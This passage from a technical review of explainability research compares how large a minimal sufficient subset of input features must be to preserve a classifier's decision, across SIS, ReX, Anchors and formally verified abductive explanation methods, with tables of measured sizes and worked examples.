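| Older convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet50) | 7.2–7.3 | 297–330 |
| ResNet50 with newer training recipes | 5.9–6.4 | 332–592 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Transformers without distillation | 7.5–8.8 | 2,408–7,268 |
| Transformers with distillation | 5.5–5.9 | 254–468 |

Distillation, which here means training a transformer to imitate a convolutional network, cut the average for the transformer DeiT-S from 7.7 patches to 5.8 with almost no change to the architecture. Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if its confidence falls gradually as patches disappear, and disjunctive if it relies on any one of several small combinations of patches and fails quickly when one of them is incomplete.

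In a ConvNeXt variant, replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation (both rescale a network's internal signals) reduced the number of smaller subsets from 3,090 to 673, while the average sufficient set barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.5 patches. A minimal subset meets the chosen threshold and its smaller subsets miss it, but its size is a poor guide to how far their confidence drops.

Kelly and colleagues object to the 90% cut-off because a set of pixels can reach 90% of the original confidence while another class scores higher. This can happen only when the network's confidence on the full photograph is 56% or less, since 90% of anything higher is more than half. For photographs above 56%, the cut-off is stricter than ReX's rule, which accepts a set as soon as the label comes first, however low the confidence.

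The studies' results on architecture also conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that transformers trained without distillation needed more of the image than most convolutional networks, and Chockler and colleagues found that ViT-B/32 needed 16.9% of it, against 3.3% for ResNet50. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, nearly all the transformers needed less than the ResNets. Given how much the models' training differed, neither type seems to need fewer pixels in general.

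### The two figures for Inception v3

Batched Gradient SIS kept Inception v3 at 90% confidence with 9.14% of the image, while ReX needed 23.9% to keep the label. The different stopping rules cannot explain this gap, because keeping the label is easier than keeping 90% confidence. A perfect search under ReX's rule would find sets no larger than those found under the 90% rule.

The low-confidence photographs in the ReX sample could explain some of the gap. Only 23,080 of the 50,000 validation photographs met the 90% confidence threshold that Carter and colleagues set. If the confident photographs averaged 9.14% of pixels in both studies, the others would have to average about 37% for the overall average to reach 23.9%. That looks unlikely, because in the ReX results for this network, wrong predictions, which are usually less confident, averaged 27.1% and correct ones 23.1%.

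In a more direct test, reported in the supplement to the 2021 paper, Carter and colleagues kept the top-ranked 10% of pixels in every validation photograph, whatever the confidence, and ran the original Inception v3 on them. It classified 73.9% correctly, compared with 77.2% of the full photographs. So about 96% of the photographs that the network gets right seem to have a sufficient subset of 10% or less. Even if the rest needed every pixel, the average would be below 14%, well under the 23.1% that ReX found for correct predictions. Most of this gap must come from how the two methods search for pixels, unless the teams used differently trained copies of Inception v3.

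The likely reason is the layout of the pixels. Batched Gradient SIS can pick pixels anywhere, and for Inception v3 it picked many along the borders. ReX scores rectangles, so it favours compact regions and would miss a combination of pixels scattered thinly over the background. Chockler and colleagues assume that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles. They accept that this assumption can fail in principle but say they do not see it fail in practice.

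For ResNet50, by contrast, ReX did better than the gradient search. ReX needed only 3.3% of the pixels on average, but when Carter and colleagues kept the 10% that their gradient search ranked highest, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. With 20% of the pixels, it was 68.4%. The two studies may again have used different trained weights. Neither search is reliably better. Each gives an upper bound on the minimum number of pixels, so the smaller of the two results would be a safer estimate for any one photograph.

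### Sets for wrong predictions

The studies also disagree about wrong predictions, which had smaller pixel sets than correct ones in the CIFAR-10 study and larger sets in the ImageNet study. The ImageNet difference is small, 2.6% of the image with a standard error of 0.4, and for each of the most accurate models it is based on only 50 to 55 wrong predictions. Some of those predictions may be correct, because some ImageNet labels are wrong.

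The stopping rules could matter because many ImageNet mistakes are close calls between similar classes. The best model of every family classified one photograph labelled "grey fox" as "hyena". To keep that prediction, ReX has to restore pixels until "hyena" beats every other class, including "grey fox", which is harder when a rival is strong. A 99% threshold removes such cases from the sample, since the other classes can share at most 1% between them. The network made the remaining mistakes with great confidence, perhaps because of a small misleading pattern. On this account, hesitant mistakes need more pixels than correct predictions and confident mistakes need fewer, so both findings could be right.

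Carter and colleagues found the gap at every threshold they tried. This counts against the threshold explanation, because if the threshold were the whole cause, the gap should shrink as the threshold falls. However, they did not test requiring only the same label. Running ReX on confident mistakes alone would be a good test, and Kelly and colleagues list the effect of confidence as future work. The datasets also differ, with ten broad classes in CIFAR-10 and 1,000 often similar ones in ImageNet, so the explanation remains a guess.

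### What replaces the removed pixels

Zeros, average colours, random colours, noise and blur are all common replacements for image pixels.

Jiang and colleagues compared blur with zeros, which they call grey, on four of their models, using the same search and cut-off.

| Model | Patches needed with blur | Patches needed with grey |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.28 | 7.65 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.14 | 6.98 |
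| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.01 | 6.99 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled transformer) | 5.50 | 6.33 |

The changes are 5% to 15%, far smaller than the effect of the search, but large enough to reorder the models. Swin-T needs the most patches of the four with blur, but ResNet50 needs the most with grey, and Swin-T is then level with ConvNeXt-T. The finding that transformers without distillation need more of the image therefore depends partly on the blur. Jiang and colleagues suggest that grey may also weaken the evidence for competing classes, so Swin-T needs fewer patches for a confident prediction.

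For the other three models, and for the VGG network that Shitole and colleagues tested, blur gave smaller sets, perhaps partly because it does not fully remove the information in the pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Saachi Jain, Hadi Salman and colleagues blurred whole ImageNet photographs and could still roughly make out what many of them showed. The blurred region still gives the network evidence for the label, so the count omits some of the information the network used. Replacing pixels with zeros avoids this problem but adds sharp edges, which may themselves affect the prediction.

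### Whether blanked images are a fair test

A photograph with 95% of its pixels blanked is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's answer may depend as much on the blanking as on the remaining pixels.

Jain, Salman and colleagues removed 16-by-16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, ViT-S. As they blacked out more patches, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its answer often changed even when they removed the least prominent patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions had little connection to the original class. Filling the patches with average colours, random colours or noise gave similar results, while blurring them reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

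Carter and colleagues report in their supplement that an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of each image's pixels reached 64.5% accuracy. The ordinary Inception v3 gets only 0.75% of such images right, because it was not trained on them and cannot use the information in the random pixels.

Filling the removed pixels with a blank area can make the measured sets too large or too small. For most photographs, the blank area shifts the prediction towards an unrelated class, so the search has to keep extra pixels to counter it. The set is then larger than the network would need if it could ignore the missing parts. For a photograph of a crossword puzzle, the blank area may supply some of the evidence, which makes the set too small. If the blank image already gets the right label, the only explanation under Chockler and colleagues' definition is the empty set. Differences between models may also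 partly reflect how well each one handles blanks. Kelly and colleagues suggest that models with large sets, such as Inception, are less able to handle ReX's altered images.

A search also tests a very large number of strange images and keeps one that works, so its result could be a fluke. The location of ReX's pixels is some evidence against this. On the VOC2012 dataset, where people have outlined the objects, 64% of the pixels that ReX kept for ResNet50 lay inside the outline, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. Chockler and colleagues also pasted blank patches onto ImageNet photographs without changing the network's label, and 97% of the pixels that ReX kept lay outside the patches. Flukes are a stronger objection to the scattered border pixels that Batched Gradient SIS kept for Inception v3.

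One remedy is to train the network on incomplete images, an approach Jain, Salman and colleagues adapted from Remove and Retrain, a method by Hooker and colleagues. After training with half of the patches missing, ResNet-50 kept its predictions much better when patches were removed. But a subset of pixels that is sufficient for the retrained network may not be sufficient for the original.

Transformers process an image as a list of patches, so an experimenter can delete patches without choosing a replacement value. ViT-S mostly kept its predictions when the team removed patches this way, and retraining it on incomplete images changed little. Blacking out the pixels affected ViT-S more than deleting patches did, but less than it affected ResNet-50. Deletion would be a better baseline test for the ViT and EVA models, but Kelly and colleagues used ReX's default replacement value, zero, for every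 model.

A generative model could also fill the gaps with plausible content. The images would look more natural, but if the kept pixels show a dog's ear, the generator will probably add a dog. The classifier would then keep its label with very few of the original pixels, partly because the generator supplied the rest of the dog. Sampling many fillings and counting how often the label stays the same would turn this into the probabilistic test, with the generator as the chosen distribution.

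## Anchors: short rules that hold for most variations of the input

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) turned the probabilistic test into a search for short if-then rules. An anchor is a list of conditions that the input meets and that nearly guarantee the model's output whenever they all hold. For example, an LSTM network rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, and its anchor was the words "not" and "bad". The network almost always rates other sentences that contain both words as positive too.

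An anchor's length is its number of conditions, which corresponds to the size k of a sufficient subset. For a numeric column in a table, though, a condition usually allows a range, such as an age between 28 and 37, not just the exact value in the input.

### Precision and coverage

A rule's precision is the fraction of the altered inputs satisfying it for which the model's decision stays the same. This is the share that the probabilistic test measures, with the rule in place of the kept features. A rule's coverage is the fraction of all altered inputs that satisfy it. Both depend on the perturbation distribution, from which the altered inputs are drawn.

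A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a target, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. If several rules reach it, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, because it applies to the most inputs. Adding a condition can lower coverage but never raise it. It usually raises precision, but in the eight-feature example, keeping x3 made the decision less stable.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a different perturbation distribution for each type of data. For text, they replaced words outside the rule with words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. For tables, they kept the conditions in the rule and took the rest of the row from a real dataset. For photographs, they cut the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and covered the patches outside the rule with a different image.

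### How the search works

The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. It keeps the ten rules with the highest precision, extends each by one more condition, and repeats. This is a beam search, like the one Shitole and colleagues used on image patches. When a rule passes the 95% target and has higher coverage than the best anchor so far, the search records it as the new best. It drops any candidate whose coverage is no higher than the best anchor's. A rule that contains every feature of the input always passes, so the search can always return an anchor.

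Nobody can compute a rule's precision exactly for a large model, so the search estimates it from samples, each of which requires a run of the model. To limit the number of runs, Ribeiro and colleagues treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is about choosing which of several uncertain options to try next. Their algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence range for each candidate's precision. In the simplest case, where it needs a single winner, it repeatedly draws one more sample for the current leader and one for the rival with the highest upper bound, so poor candidates use few runs. It stops when the rival's upper bound is at most 10 percentage points above the leader's lower bound. If it is still unclear whether the winner meets the 95% target, the search keeps sampling it until its range lies entirely above or below the target.

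Building a rule up one word at a time seems risky when words help only in combination, as "lovely" and "smell" did in the beer review. Anchors has less trouble with this because it varies the words outside the rule instead of deleting them. If "smell" remains in half of the altered reviews, fixing "lovely" already raises the precision, so the search is more likely to keep it.

### An example with numbers

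Suppose a made-up model predicts that a loan applicant will default. The applicant has a credit score below 650, rents a home and wants to borrow more than $10,000. The search has already picked the condition on the credit score and is looking for a second one. For an observed precision p from n samples, a simple version of the confidence range contains every q for which

n × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ ln(1/0.05)

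The actual algorithm uses a wider range, because it compares many candidates at once.

| Rule | Coverage | Samples that keep the prediction | Range for the true precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 650 | 30% | 84 of 100 | 73.8–91.6% |
| Score below 650, rents | 15% | 88 of 100 | 78.6–94.4% |
| Score below 650, loan above $10,000 | 12% | 97 of 100 | 90.9–99.5% |

The rule with only the credit score fails because even its upper bound is below 95%. Of the two longer rules, the one with the loan amount is chosen because the renter rule's upper bound is only 3.5 points above the loan rule's lower bound. But 97 out of 100 is not enough to establish a precision of 95%. If the rate stays the same, 970 out of 1,000 raises the lower bound to 95.5%, and the rule becomes an anchor. The extra condition reduces coverage by 60%, from 30% of applicants to 12%.

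### Measured lengths

Most of the example anchors that Ribeiro and colleagues print are very short. For boosted trees trained on Lending Club loans, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict a bad loan. Rules for income and for re-arrest after prison had two to five conditions. For one photograph, a model that answers questions about pictures replied "dog" to almost any question beginning with "What", so that word alone was the anchor. These are selected examples, and the paper gives no average length.

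The anchors paper reports average coverage, the share of new cases an anchor applies to, for three types of model on three tabular datasets. Depending on the model, coverage was 16.6% to 28.6% for loans, 7.6% to 10.7% for people in the Adult income data, and 1.1% to 6.8% for re-arrest cases. Measured precision on these new cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%.

Short rules helped 26 students predict a model's output on new cases in a user study. The students saw either anchors with one to five conditions or LIME explanations with at most five terms. After one explanation on the Adult data, students with anchors were right every time they chose to answer and took 13 seconds per prediction. Students with LIME were right 68.3% of the time and took 28.5 seconds. But students answered only 43.1% of cases with anchors, against 89.2% with LIME, and after a second explanation accuracy was about equal.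 The study didn't test whether people could use a rule with 30 conditions.

Later experiments found anchors of that length and longer. The table combines text and image results from Bassan, Eliav and Gur, whose self-explaining networks appeared earlier, with results from *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025). The second paper used LSTMs that predict the next step in a company's records, such as support tickets or loan applications. Both teams stopped each search after ten minutes and probably used the software's default target of 95%.

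| Model and data | Average anchor size | Share of the input | Searches that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, IMDB film reviews | – | 1.12% | 20.1% |
| BERT-base, SNLI sentence pairs | – | 10% | 3.6% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | about 70 pixels | 8.98% | 0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | about 214 pixels | 20.88% | 0% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | – | 20.29% | 1.1% |
| LSTM, help-desk tickets | 30.8 of 285 values | 10.8% | 4.7% |
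| LSTM, loan applications (BPI12wc) | 78.7 of 814 values | 9.7% | 74.4% |
| LSTM, IT incidents (BPI13in) | 126.9 of 2,214 values | 5.7% | 95.7% |
| LSTM, loan offers (BPI17o) | 14.3 of 65 values | 21.9% | 0% |

The totals for the LSTMs follow from the longest record and the number of values per event. Both the totals and the anchor sizes include the zeros that pad shorter records.

The averages include only searches that finished, and the searches that ran out of time would probably often have produced long rules. The IMDB figure may therefore be too low, and the IT incident figure covers fewer than 5% of the cases.

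### What makes an anchor long

A small voting model shows how much an anchor's length can vary for a single input. The model has 20 features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least t of them equal 1. The input is all ones. Altered inputs keep the features in the rule at 1 and change each of the others to 0 with some probability.

| Votes needed (t) | Chance that a free feature becomes 0 | Precision target | Conditions in the shortest anchor |
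|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 95% | 1 |
| 12 | 50% | 95% | 9 |
| 18 | 50% | 95% | 18 |
| 12 | 10% | 95% | 1 |
| 12 | 100% | 95% | 12 |
| 12 | 50% | 90% | 8 |
| 12 | 50% | 99% | 11 |

With t at 12, the anchor for the same input and model can have one condition or 12, depending only on how often the free features change. Changing the precision target varies the length between 8 and 11. The distance from the decision boundary matters most in this model. With t at 6, the input has 14 votes to spare, and any single feature is enough for a rule. With t at 18, it has two to spare, and the rule needs nearly all the features.

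Ribeiro and colleagues report a long anchor for a prediction near the decision boundary. A model gave a married blue-collar worker in the Adult data a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. The anchor had nine conditions, out of only 12 features, and included the worker's country, race, age range and education. Almost any change to the worker's data changed the prediction.

Anchors can be short because a 95% precision target allows exceptions. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, trained simple boosted trees to classify animals. The anchor for classifying a pit viper as a reptile was that the animal has no hair, teeth or fins and gives no milk. The toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A rule proved correct for every possible animal needed six conditions.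 Most anchors fail such formal checks, which the next section covers.

The way a feature is cut into ranges also affects how many conditions a rule needs. Suppose a model rejects every applicant with a credit score below 650. If the ranges break at 650, one condition explains a rejection. If the applicant's range runs from 600 to 660, it includes people the model accepts, and the search has to look for further conditions. In the Lending Club rules, a score of at most 649 was enough alone, while a rule for scores between 649 and 699 also needed the loan amount.

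In images, the search normally has to keep or drop whole superpixels, which probably contributes to the 20.29% for ResNet50. On the same kind of images, the SIS search, which uses finer units and a fixed replacement value, kept 0.15%. The two methods also test sufficiency differently, so the gap isn't due to superpixels alone.

### How the sampler shapes text anchors

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that the default settings of the official Anchors software for text differ from the published method. The software replaces each word outside the rule with the token "UNK", independently and with probability 1/2, and it looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. For one restaurant review, the anchor was the four words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 97%. Those four words occur together in 12% of the reviews.

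On average, then, half of the other words remain when the software tests a rule. Suppose a review contains five words, any one of which is enough for a positive rating. All five disappear in only 1 of 32 samples, so even the one-word rule "the" has a precision of about 97%. Anchors for long, one-sided reviews therefore understate how many words the model needs.

The BERT results fit this account. For IMDB, 89.1% of anchors kept the model's label when random words replaced all the other words, but only 39.6% did when mask tokens were used instead. Random words may still carry some sentiment, unlike mask tokens.

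By the same arithmetic, an anchor can omit an important word. Lopardo and colleagues tested a model that rates a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor normally includes both words. But if "very" appears five times, the chance that every copy disappears is 1/32, or 3.1%. That is within the 5% the target allows, so the software usually returns "good" alone. With four copies the chance is 6.25%, and "very" stays in the rule.

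Changing the sampler can make the rules much longer. Bassan, Eliav and Gur also ran the software with its option of replacing words with similar ones. The average anchor grew from 10% to 18% of the input for the SNLI sentence pairs, but only from 1.12% to 1.16% for IMDB.

### Unstable rules

Confident predictions often have many equally short anchors, and the software effectively picks one at random. Lopardo and colleagues measured this on a linear model, where they could calculate which words should come first. On IMDB reviews, the overlap between the anchor and the expected words was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.59 for reviews that the model classified with less than 75% confidence. An anchor's length may thus be fairly stable even though its words are not.

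*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) compared Anchors with LORE, a method that fits a small decision tree around the input and reads a rule from it. Anchors' rules were less stable on all three tabular datasets, and they covered fewer cases. In a credit example, the anchor had two conditions and the LORE rule had four. A rule's length is only a rough guide to its coverage, because a short rule can still cover few cases if its conditions are rare.

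A rule's precision holds only for the distribution that produced its samples. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tested anchors for a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. The search targeted 95% precision, but the average was 66% under a different distribution for the missing pixels. In the business-process experiment, the team rechecked the anchors with new values for the free features, drawn from a uniform distribution. Between 9% and 17% of the anchors passed on three datasets, and 52% on the fourth, where few searches had finished. Even anchors with dozens of conditions were often too short to pass.

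### Transformers and language models

Few studies have measured anchor lengths on transformers. The BERT-base figures above come from 2025, but BERT dates from 2018 and is very small by current standards. There seem to be no published anchor lengths for today's large language models, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Anchors as a widely used baseline.

One likely reason is the amount of computation. For a 200-word review, the search has 200 candidate rules in the first round and, if it keeps ten of them, nearly 2,000 in the second. Each candidate needs several runs of the model. A 10,000-token prompt would have 10,000 candidates in the first round and about 100,000 in the second. With BERT, a fifth of the IMDB searches already took more than ten minutes.

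Another difficulty is that a language model writes text instead of choosing a label, so an experimenter has to decide what counts as the same output. For a translation system, Ribeiro and colleagues did this by checking whether one particular word appeared in the translation. The words "This", "is" and "question" were enough for the Portuguese output to include "Esta". The researchers left explanations of a complete output to future work. Research on large language models has instead measured how far a prompt can shrink before the answer changes, which is closer to the baseline test.

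## Subsets proved sufficient against every change within a region

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that, held at their original values, keeps the model's label for every permitted value of the other features. An anchor, by contrast, may fail on up to 5% of the inputs it covers. Ignatiev and colleagues, who trained the animal classifier in the previous section, introduced abductive explanations for neural networks in 2019 and let each of the other features take any value in its range.

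Most later studies permit only small changes. Each free feature may move by at most a perturbation radius ε from its original value, and all of them may move at once. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and 0.01 is about 2.5. A subset passes this test if no such change to the free features can overturn the decision. The decision may still change when zeros replace the other pixels.

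### Deletion with a verifier

The standard search is greedy deletion with a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. The search starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each is freed, the verifier checks whether any permitted change to the free features flips the label. If it proves that none does, the feature stays free. If it finds one that does, the search fixes the feature again permanently. One pass is enough, because a subset that fails the region test never passes with fewer fixed features.

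A verifier usually starts with bounds on the network's outputs, which are quick to compute but wider than the true ranges. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, give a small example with two inputs, x1 between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. The network's two outputs are

A = x1 + x2 + max(0, x1 − x2)
B = x1 + x2 − max(0, x1 − x2)

For the input x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, A is 1.4 and B is 0.4, so the label is A. If the search frees x2, the bounds put A between 1.1 and 1.7 and B between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges do not overlap, so x2 can stay free. If the search instead starts by freeing x1, with x2 fixed, the bounds put A between 0.2 and 1.4 and B between −0.3 and 0.9. These ranges overlap, so the bounds can't rule out a different label, and an exact solver has to check. A exceeds B only when x1 is larger than x2, so any x1 of 0.2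 or less produces a tie. The search must therefore keep x1 fixed, and the abductive explanation is {x1}.

Exact solving can take exponential time, so practical systems set a time limit. When time runs out, the usual algorithm keeps the feature, as if the verifier had found a harmful change. The resulting subset is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) give an example in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, using a small network for breast cancer data with nine features. The search kept feature 6 because the verifier found a harmful change, but it kept features 7 and 9 only because the verifier ran out of time. A certified size therefore includes both the features found to matter and those left undecided.

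### The effect of the radius

A linear model shows why the size of a sufficient subset depends so heavily on ε. Suppose the label holds while a score stays above zero, the original image scores 5, and each of its 784 pixels has a weight of 1 or −1. If m pixels are free to change by up to ε, the worst combination of changes lowers the score by m × ε, which must stay below 5. At ε = 0.006, changing all 784 pixels lowers the score by at most 4.7, so the empty set is sufficient. The smallest sufficient subset has 70 pixels at ε = 0.007, 285 at 0.01, and 685 at 0.05.

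All pixels in this model matter equally. The size of the sufficient subset measures how far the decision is from being flipped by many tiny changes combined, and it gives little information about where the evidence for the label lies.

Real networks show a similar pattern. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues varied the radius for one network that reads handwritten digits. The average sufficient set grew from 59 pixels (7.6%) at a radius of 0.007 to 153 (19.5%) at 0.010 and 219 (28.0%) at 0.012, so a radius 1.7 times as large gave sets 3.7 times as large.

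For CIFAR-10, the same team had to use a radius of 0.001 because the network was not very robust. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness step, so the region contains no other 8-bit image. Even so, the search kept about 30% of the pixels on average.

### Faster searches and smaller sets

*VeriX* (2022), by Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, combined deletion with the verifier Marabou and allowed 300 seconds for each check. It tries to free the least important pixels first, ranking them by how much the network's confidence changes when each one is set to zero or inverted.

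That ranking does not depend on the radius. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriX+, which instead computes how far the predicted label's score could fall if each pixel alone changed by up to ε. It then frees pixels in order, starting with those that could lower the score least. For a convolutional network trained on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, the new order cut the average set from 569 to 356 pixels. For one trained on digits, the average fell only from 106 to 101.

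VeriX+ also saves time by testing half of the remaining pixels at once. If the verifier proves that they can all vary together, one query replaces hundreds. If not, VeriX+ splits the group and tries again. For a given order, this produces the same set as testing one pixel at a time. The verifier also compares the predicted label with the most likely alternative first, because one failed comparison ends the check. With all its changes, the average time for the convolutional digit network fell from 439 seconds to 42.

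Bassan and colleagues shrink the network with an abstraction-refinement method, which merges neurons that behave alike and replaces each group with a range that covers the error. Any subset that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network fails the check when a pixel is dropped from the subset, the method runs the input change that caused the failure through the original network. If the label flips there too, the pixel has to stay. Otherwise the method splits some of the merged neurons and checks again.

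With a time limit of 100 seconds per digit, the search found the smallest sets, 204 pixels on average, when it started with a small network and refined it. Using the full network gave 409 pixels, because many checks were slow. A network fixed at 10% of its neurons was fast but too coarse and gave 507, while one fixed at 50% gave 286.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels together without choosing an order in advance. It uses bounds on the network to calculate how far each rival label can gain on the predicted label before overtaking it, and how much of that margin each free pixel could use up. Any group of pixels whose combined use stays within the margin for every rival can vary together without changing the predicted label.

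In the paper's example, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20. Three pixels would use 2, 7 and 3 of the first budget and 8, 4 and 3 of the second. FAME picks the pixel whose largest share of any budget is smallest, so it starts by freeing the third, at 30%. It can then free the first, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing the second would bring the first total to 12, over the budget, so that pixel stays fixed for now. FAME then recomputes the bounds while limiting how many further pixels may change at once, which tightens the bounds and often lets it free more pixels. Finally, VeriX+ removes any pixel that is still unnecessary.

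### Sizes on small image networks

The table gives average sizes for digits (n = 784 pixels) and for CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs (n = 1,024 each).

| Method | Data and network | Radius | Time per image | Average size | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | Digits, fully connected | 0.05 | 28 s | 179.5 | 22.9% |
| VeriX+ | Digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 42 s | 100.8 | 12.9% |
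| VeriX+ | Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.01 | 150 s | 333.6 | 32.6% |
| VeriX+ | Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 251 s | 355.8 | 34.7% |
| VeriX+ | CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.01 | 239 s | 465.8 | 45.5% |
| VeriX+ | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.01 | 371 s | 553.5 | 54.1% |
| Abstraction-refinement | Digits, seven hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | limit 100 s | 204.4 | 26.1% |
| Abstraction-refinement | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | limit 1,000 s | 308.2 | 30.1% |
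| Abstraction-refinement | Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | limit 10,000 s | 230.6 | 22.5% |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | Digits, fully connected | 0.05 | 14 s | 224.4 | 28.6% |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | Digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 34 s | 113.5 | 14.5% |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.01 | 9 s | 332.7 | 32.5% |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 138 s | 322.4 | 31.5% |

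The shares for colour images assume that a feature is a whole pixel. Wu and colleagues count pixels, and Bassan and colleagues keep or free a pixel's three colour channels together. Boumazouza and colleagues state this unit only for a separate CIFAR-10 experiment. They very likely used it for traffic signs too, because when they reran VeriX+ on the two traffic-sign networks they got subset sizes of 313 and 338, close to the 334 and 356 that Wu and colleagues reported. If they had counted channels, n would be 3,072 and their shares for traffic signs would be about 11%.

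An appendix to the abstraction-refinement paper gives 101.7 for the traffic signs instead of 230.6. This looks like a copying error, because 101.7 is also the standard deviation of a neighbouring entry in the main table.

The averages for VeriX+ and FAME leave out every image whose label no permitted change can flip. The empty set is sufficient for those images, so counting them as zeros would lower the averages. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary digit network with one trained on adversarial examples. Among correctly classified digits, 4% were robust in this sense for the ordinary network and 52.3% for the adversarially trained one. The remaining digits needed an average of 177 pixels for the ordinary network and 128 for the other. Counting the robust digits as zeros lowers these averages to about 170 and 61, which widens the gap between the networks from 49 pixels to about 109.

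FAME's advantage over VeriX+ is clearer in speed than in set size. In the rerun, VeriX+ needed 280 and 160 pixels for the two digit networks, and FAME needed 224 and 114. But Wu and colleagues had reported 180 and 101 for VeriX+ on the same networks. The cause of the difference is unclear, though different machines, software settings or test images could contribute. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's sets were larger than those from the VeriX+ rerun (333 pixels against 313), but FAME took 9 seconds instead of 56.

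Training may matter as much as the search method. De Palma and colleagues tested a digit network with the same two hidden layers of ten neurons as the fully connected network above. Their sets averaged only 71 pixels, or 9.0%, even though the radius was twice as large. They had trained the network with a penalty on large weights, which tends to push many weights to zero. Pixels whose weights are all zero can change without affecting the decision, which would explain the small sets, though the two networks may also differ in other ways.

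For the ordinary digit network, Wu and colleagues found that wrong predictions needed an average of 399 pixels and correct ones 177. The ReX results on ImageNet show the same pattern, but the SIS results on CIFAR-10 do not. The explanation suggested for ReX, a strong rival label, would also fit here. A simple classifier that used only the size of the set and the network's confidence told right predictions from wrong ones with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs.

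### Heuristic subsets under the same test

Bassan and colleagues also checked whether the subsets from Anchors and SIS would pass. They ran both methods on 100 images from each dataset and used the radii in the table above.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors: share proved sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS: share proved sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

Neither method is designed to pass this test, but the low scores show that a small subset from either one gives little protection against deliberately chosen changes, even tiny ones. Some subsets may pass only because the image is already robust, in which case any subset would be sufficient.

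The audit may also understate how many subsets are sufficient, because the verifier works with approximate bounds and can fail to prove that a sufficient subset is sufficient. In the earlier test of SIS subsets on digits, by contrast, 98.1% of decisions survived an automated attack on the other pixels. That test used different networks and a different kind of evidence. An attack can miss a harmful change, so it can overstate the share of sufficient subsets. For any one network, the true share lies between the figures that the two methods would give.

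*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) finds small sets of pixels without certifying that they are sufficient. For each image, it trains a small network to draw a mask, penalising every pixel kept and any change in the classifier's label, output probabilities or internal signals. The training also penalises masks that lose the label when random noise fills the hidden pixels. On a three-layer digit classifier, 8 to 16 pixels, or about 1–2% of the image, were enough to preserve both the label and the confidence. The certified sets for digits in the table contain 13% to 29% of the pixels.

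This gap arises because the region test covers the worst combination, in which hundreds of small changes all push towards the same rival label. Blanking and random noise do not target the network's weaknesses, even though hiding nearly the whole image is a much bigger change than adjusting each pixel by 0.05. EXP-CAM does not prove that its sets would survive the worst combination.

### Lower bounds and the distance to the minimum

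All these sizes are upper bounds on the minimum. In *Towards Formal XAI* (2022), Shahaf Bassan and Guy Katz show how a verifier can also give lower bounds. If changing one feature alone can flip the label, every sufficient subset must include that feature, because leaving it free would allow the flip. If changing two features together can flip the label, every sufficient subset must include at least one of them. The lower bound is the size of the smallest set that contains every such single feature and at least one feature from every such pair.

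In the eight-feature example at the start of the report, changing x1, x2 or x4 alone flips the output, so at least three features must stay. Because the set {x1, x2, x4} has exactly three, it is a minimum.

The bound can also show that a found set may be much too large. In the 100-feature example, where the output is 1 if x1 = 1 or if all the others equal 1, no single change flips the output, but changing x1 together with any other feature does. All of these pairs contain x1, so the lower bound is 1. Greedy deletion could return the other 99 features, which is 99 times the lower bound and, because x1 alone is sufficient, 99 times more than necessary.

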